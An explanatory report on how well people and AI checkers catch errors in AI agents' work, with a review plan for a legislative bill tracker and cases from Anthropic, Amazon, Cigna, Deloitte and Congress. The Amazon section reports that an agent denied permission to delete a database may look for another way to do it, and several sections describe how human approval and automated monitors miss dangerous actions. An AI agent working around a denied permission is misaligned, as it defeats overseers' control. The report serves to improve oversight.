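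A weaker model can be a more independent checker, but it also objects to more correct records. The small open models shared few errors with the leading ones, with a correlation of 0.07, but were right only about 66% of the time. At roughly these rates, if a leading model produced 1,000 records and 80 were wrong, another leading model would object to 32 of the wrong records and 32 correct ones. A small open model would object to about 44 of the wrong records and about 300 correct ones.

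Similar patterns appear in other tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge were wrong on the same items, so passing items from one to the other gained little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, but its method exaggerates the overlap because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

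An AI checker's accuracy depends on what it reads as well as on which model it is. The AI checkers that Shah and colleagues tested missed outdated citations when an incomplete record suggested that the old document was still in force. A plain lookup without AI catches every replacement listed in the record but misses any that the record omits. So software should compare version numbers, and the AI checker should get the official texts without the tracker's status field.

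A checker might also catch many errors by searching the agent's log for evidence against them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and the agents usually did nothing about it. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often a checker would find apparent contradictions in successful ones.

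Because models share so many errors, a tracker should let an AI checker add items to the reviewer's queue but never approve any. Otherwise, the second model's agreement would make a shared mistake seem more credible.

### A review plan for a bill tracker

The plan below uses the earlier invented case, in which an agent reports 225 of 10,000 bills, and assumes this is one week's work. "Tested" means an experiment in another field compared the arrangement with an alternative. "Inferred" means the step follows from arithmetic or from errors researchers have measured. None of the experiments tested these steps on bill records.

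| Step | Hours a week | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies status, sponsors and action dates from the legislature's data, and blocks any summary of an old version | None | Inferred |
| The reviewer checks the relevance of all 225 bills against their own wording, at one minute each | 3.75 | Inferred |
| For 40 bills that create or change duties, the reviewer enters the start date and main change from the official text before seeing the agent's answers, at ten minutes each | 6.7 | Tested in other tasks |
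| For the 10 most important of those, a second person does the same independently | 1.7 | Tested on images, with mixed results |
| A different AI model compares every record with the official text and flags perhaps 10 for a five-minute check | 0.8 | Tested in other tasks, with mixed results |
| The reviewer fully checks 20 of the other records, chosen at random | 1.7 | Inferred |
| The reviewer checks up to 56 bills that a second tracker reported and the agent did not | 4.7 | Inferred |
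| The reviewer looks at the 30 rejected bills closest to the cutoff, at one minute each | 0.5 | Untested |
| Software plants five errors like the agent's real ones, tells the reviewer the result and removes them before publication | 0.4 | Tested on images |
| When a bill's text changes, software reopens the fields that depend on it | Varies | Inferred |

Apart from amendments, this takes about 20 hours, compared with 18.75 for a five-minute check of every reported bill. Most records get only a relevance check and a comparison by AI, which keeps the extra time small but means that some wrong summaries of minor bills will be published. In exchange, reviewers spend about a quarter of the hours looking for omissions, which the uniform check would never find.

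The plan selects bills for careful review by how serious an error would be and does not use the agent's confidence. After a few months, the random checks will show whether the agent's low-confidence records are wrong more often than the others. If they are, the tracker can start using confidence to choose which minor bills get a full check.

If the 20 hours are not available, using a second person is the easiest step to drop, because it has the weakest evidence relative to the time it takes. The second tracker should stay, because it finds omissions much faster than reading rejected bills at random.

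A team could also test the ten-minute step by planting wrong start dates and using software to randomise whether the reviewer sees the agent's date before or after entering their own. To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of errors caught, the team would need about 80 planted errors in each group. At five a week, that would take about 32 weeks, or less if several organisations pooled their results.

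## What field studies and documented failures show

Organisations that run AI agents often have people check them, but few have measured how well the checking works. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or on trial. Its summary reports that 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation.

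That figure comes from only 31 respondents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could tick several methods, so human checking may not have been the main method for the roughly 23 who ticked it. "Human evaluation" here covers both expert testing before an agent's launch and review of its daily output.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers), so they had no fixed standard for measuring the agent or its reviewers. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes show up only later, as lost money or a delay for the patient. A bill tracker has the same problem, because a wrong start date may do no visible harm until the real deadline has passed.

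Every interviewed team that used an AI model as a judge also used human review. The judge scored its confidence in each answer, and experts checked the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is a safeguard in this selective review because it can expose errors in answers the judge scored as high-confidence. Pan and colleagues did not measure how many errors the experts missed.

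### How developers check an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how developers check agents' work. It draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it run.

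The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. Some read its plan and assumed that it had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, although people in the coding experiment failed to fix most of the defects that passed its automatic check. Many skimmed, and those who lacked the knowledge to judge the work tended to trust the agent. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, found that the lines "looked legit", and released it.

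Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right if both agents run on leading models, which make many of the same errors.

One developer interviewed read and approved every line of code. Colleagues relied on this person's exact knowledge of the code to make decisions in meetings, so a careless review could have caused embarrassment within days. A single interview is weak evidence, but the arrangement would be easy to copy. For example, a legislative tracker could have the person who approves a bill record also brief the client on that bill.

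Developers also complained that when they asked the agent to fix one problem, it might change other parts of the code, so they had to review everything again. An agent that rebuilds a bill record after an amendment can create the same problem, which is another reason to reopen only the fields that the amendment affects.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than people can read. That may be reasonable for a prototype that nobody will rely on. The interviews can't show how much harm the shortcuts do, because the researchers did not measure missed errors, and these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that were easy to check.

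### Approval logs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they object readily when they have an opinion about what they are reading. A plan covers the whole task, whereas a permission request may concern one technical command among dozens, in the middle of other work.

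The 97% covers only the requests that users still see, and many users have turned some or all of them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time skipped the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on code in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions.

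| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to the automated check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

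Detection also fell during the session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the common belief that repeated approval wears attention down, though the effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, and people who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. If so, part of the fall comes from comparing different people.

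Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, a change that also lets customers run its agent for longer. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than ordinary users. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, although blocking too many is also a problem.

People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people would stop an agent from exceeding its task. Those who approved actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw and refused the rest, about 60%. Each person saw seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Rarity could explain part of the difference between 60% and 13.6%, but the tasks and participants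 also differed.

### Approving an action and verifying a record

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, advises teams to treat action approval and code review as separate checks. The same division applies to a monitoring pipeline. Approving an action requires judging its possible consequences and whether to allow it, whereas verifying a record requires checking whether a statement is true, usually against another document.

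Records are easier to check in some ways. The reviewer can set aside an hour for them instead of answering interruptions, and the official text usually shows whether a record is correct. Mistakes are also easier to undo before publication. But a wrong date is harder to notice than a command to delete a folder, which looks dangerous to anyone who can read it. Anthropic's 13.6% could therefore be too high or too low for bill reviewers, so it can't serve as an estimate for them.

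Where in a run an error starts also affects which check can catch it. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. If an agent opens the wrong version of a bill at its second step, every later request will look reasonable, so a person approving those requests is unlikely to catch the mistake.

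A system can also return a final answer after a run has crashed. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who received only the answer might not know that anything had gone wrong. A pipeline should therefore mark a record as failed whenever a run ends early, and send it back instead of placing it in the ordinary queue.

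### Amazon's argument against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that human approval fails quickly because people stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his comparison with an emergency-room nurse, who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one.

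Brandwine attributes this decline to shortcuts becoming normal when nothing bad happens. He gives no figures for it, and Anthropic's session data are the closest available.

At Amazon, limits on what agents can do replace much of the approval process. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and the system narrows that access for each task. Each agent has its own identity, so the activity log records that it acted on behalf of a particular person. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does.

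Brandwine says that an agent denied permission to delete a database may look for another way to delete it. The agent behaves much better when told why the action is forbidden. The Next Web notes that none of these measures is foolproof.

The limits would also do little to prevent false records, since an agent allowed to fill in a start date can fill in the wrong one. A log can show who is responsible for the mistake, but somebody still has to find it. Brandwine's argument is therefore persuasive against asking people to approve every step, but much less so against having them check facts. A tracker could let its agent read public sources and write drafts without approval, block all other actions, and have the reviewer focus on the drafts.

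According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. In one of them, an agent gave bad advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Access limits would not have stopped the agent from relying on the wiki, but an engineer who knew the system might have recognised that the advice was out of date. Wharton's account doesn't show whether the extra reviews have prevented any failures.

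Writing permission rules in advance can also work less well than approving each action. In the experiment on overreaching agents, people who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points, in the first randomised sample), possibly because they did not foresee what the agent would try. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

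Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to focus their attention where they think it matters. This could be better supervision than routine approval, provided that problems are visible while the agent works.

### Cigna's doctors

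A reviewer with full authority can still have no real chance to review. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether Cigna accepted the claimed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna did not, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed the denials without opening the patients' files.

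Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments. Cigna also said that the review did not deny anyone treatment because it happened after patients had received their care, but it could still leave a patient with a bill.

Cigna's doctors were qualified and authorized to overrule the software, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record. Consult's experts had similarly little time per response, but they read only a sample, whereas a doctor approved every denial at Cigna.

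The case doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, since mismatched codes can be a legitimate reason to refuse payment. To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would have to read a random sample of the files. Successful appeals are a poor substitute because many patients never appeal.

### Deloitte's references

In 2025, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report with false references that neither the firm nor the department had caught. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report, which assessed a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

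Deloitte corrected the report in October 2025, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the changes did not affect the report's substance or recommendations.

The public accounts do not establish who had checked the references or how long they spent. Both organisations could have checked them, since anyone can look up a book or a judgment, and the department had the authority to refuse the report. Perhaps each assumed that the other had checked. Rudge had the advantage of knowing the work of one of the scholars cited, and recognised that a book attributed to her was not real.

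Publicized failures can't be used to calculate an error rate. This report came to light because an expert happened to read it closely, and similar reports without such a reader would not reach the news. For a tracker, invented sources are also among the easier errors to prevent, because software can check each bill number against the legislature's list and block any record whose number isn't there.

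### AI-drafted bills in the House

Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn proposals from members of the US House of Representatives into legal text. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, relays a Politico report that staff and outside groups now bring bills written with ChatGPT and Claude to the office. The report includes the claim that fixing such bills takes the office longer than writing them from scratch would.

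That claim comes from one anonymous person who had advised the office on technology, although Politico interviewed eight current and former officials. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes it to the plural "sources". The claim is plausible from someone close to the work, but the articles give no timings for the two methods, so we can't tell from them how often it is true.

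Former staff describe specific errors, which makes their account more credible. AI drafts may confuse a tax credit with a deduction, or define "state" so narrowly that a programme excludes Washington, DC, and tribal nations. They also cite earlier statutes incorrectly. The text still reads well, but these mistakes change who receives money, and only someone who knows the existing law is likely to notice them.

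The office has that expertise but is short of time. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) reports that requests rose 72%, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the same period of 2025. The office's 73 attorneys averaged about 77 requests each, up from around 50 two years earlier. Their average experience was 12.1 years, down from 15.5 in 2018. Burke does not attribute the increase in requests to AI, and requests had been growing for several Congresses.

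Members of Congress can also choose how much checking they want. To save time, the office created a "formatting only" service, which arranges a client's proposed text without legal review. If a member submitted an AI-drafted bill through this service, experienced lawyers would handle it but would not be responsible for finding legal errors. An outsider who heard that the bill had "gone through" the office could easily assume that the lawyers had checked it for such errors.

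The office's Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a proposal would change existing law, handles uncertainty more safely. According to Engadget, it returns an error when it can't tell where a change belongs, which gives the lawyer a specific problem to resolve. A bill tracker could do the same with an ambiguous effective date by leaving the field blank and explaining why, instead of choosing the most likely date.

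### A check that stopped the summaries

Staff at the Congressional Research Service tested six AI models over two years on summaries of about 1,000 bills and rejected nearly all the results. Fewer than 3% met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026).

This figure is unusually relevant to bill tracking but hard to interpret. Donfried did not name the models, and some were probably well out of date by the hearing. A summary could fail because it was false or badly organised, and the published figure does not separate the two. Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year, partly to pay for better models, so a low success rate supported the request.

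The reviewers worked in much better conditions than those at Cigna. They were specialists with a written standard, and the service could refuse to publish the summaries. In remarks published in the Committee on House Administration's *Top takeaways from full committee hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried explains that staff have since divided the work of summarising a bill into separate steps, and that AI could help with some of them, such as identifying bills about to reach the House floor. An analyst can check that result much faster than a summary.

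Elsewhere in Congress, checking can be much lighter. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna was asked about an amendment summary that her office had submitted with the words "Claude responded" still in it. A careful reader should have noticed them. The incident can't show how often summaries are submitted unread, because those without such an obvious trace leave no public evidence of whether anyone read them.

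### What European law counts as a real check

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign whatever the software decides, so European data protection law has had to distinguish real human decisions from token ones.

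Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as automated if an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. European law did not govern Cigna's American claims, but its doctors would probably have met the requirements for authority and competence but not the requirement to consider all the relevant data.

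In a December 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended the restriction by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply to the score even if a lender's employee nominally makes the final choice.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The Act also requires that they can remain aware of automation bias, although the flight simulator experiment suggests that knowing a machine can fail gives little protection. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary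 competence, training and authority, and support them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues expect these duties to conflict with developers' time-saving shortcuts. Neither Article 14 nor the data protection guidelines set a minimum time per decision or a minimum detection rate for reviewers. An organisation could give its reviewers training, authority and a working stop button and still not know how many errors they miss.

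The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

An ordinary bill tracker is unlikely to count as high-risk, because the list does not include following legislation for a company or charity. Article 22 of the GDPR would rarely apply either, because a record of a bill does not normally decide anything about an individual. But the list does include AI systems intended to help courts research and interpret the law, so a company that adapted its tracker for judges would have to check whether Article 14 of the AI Act applied.
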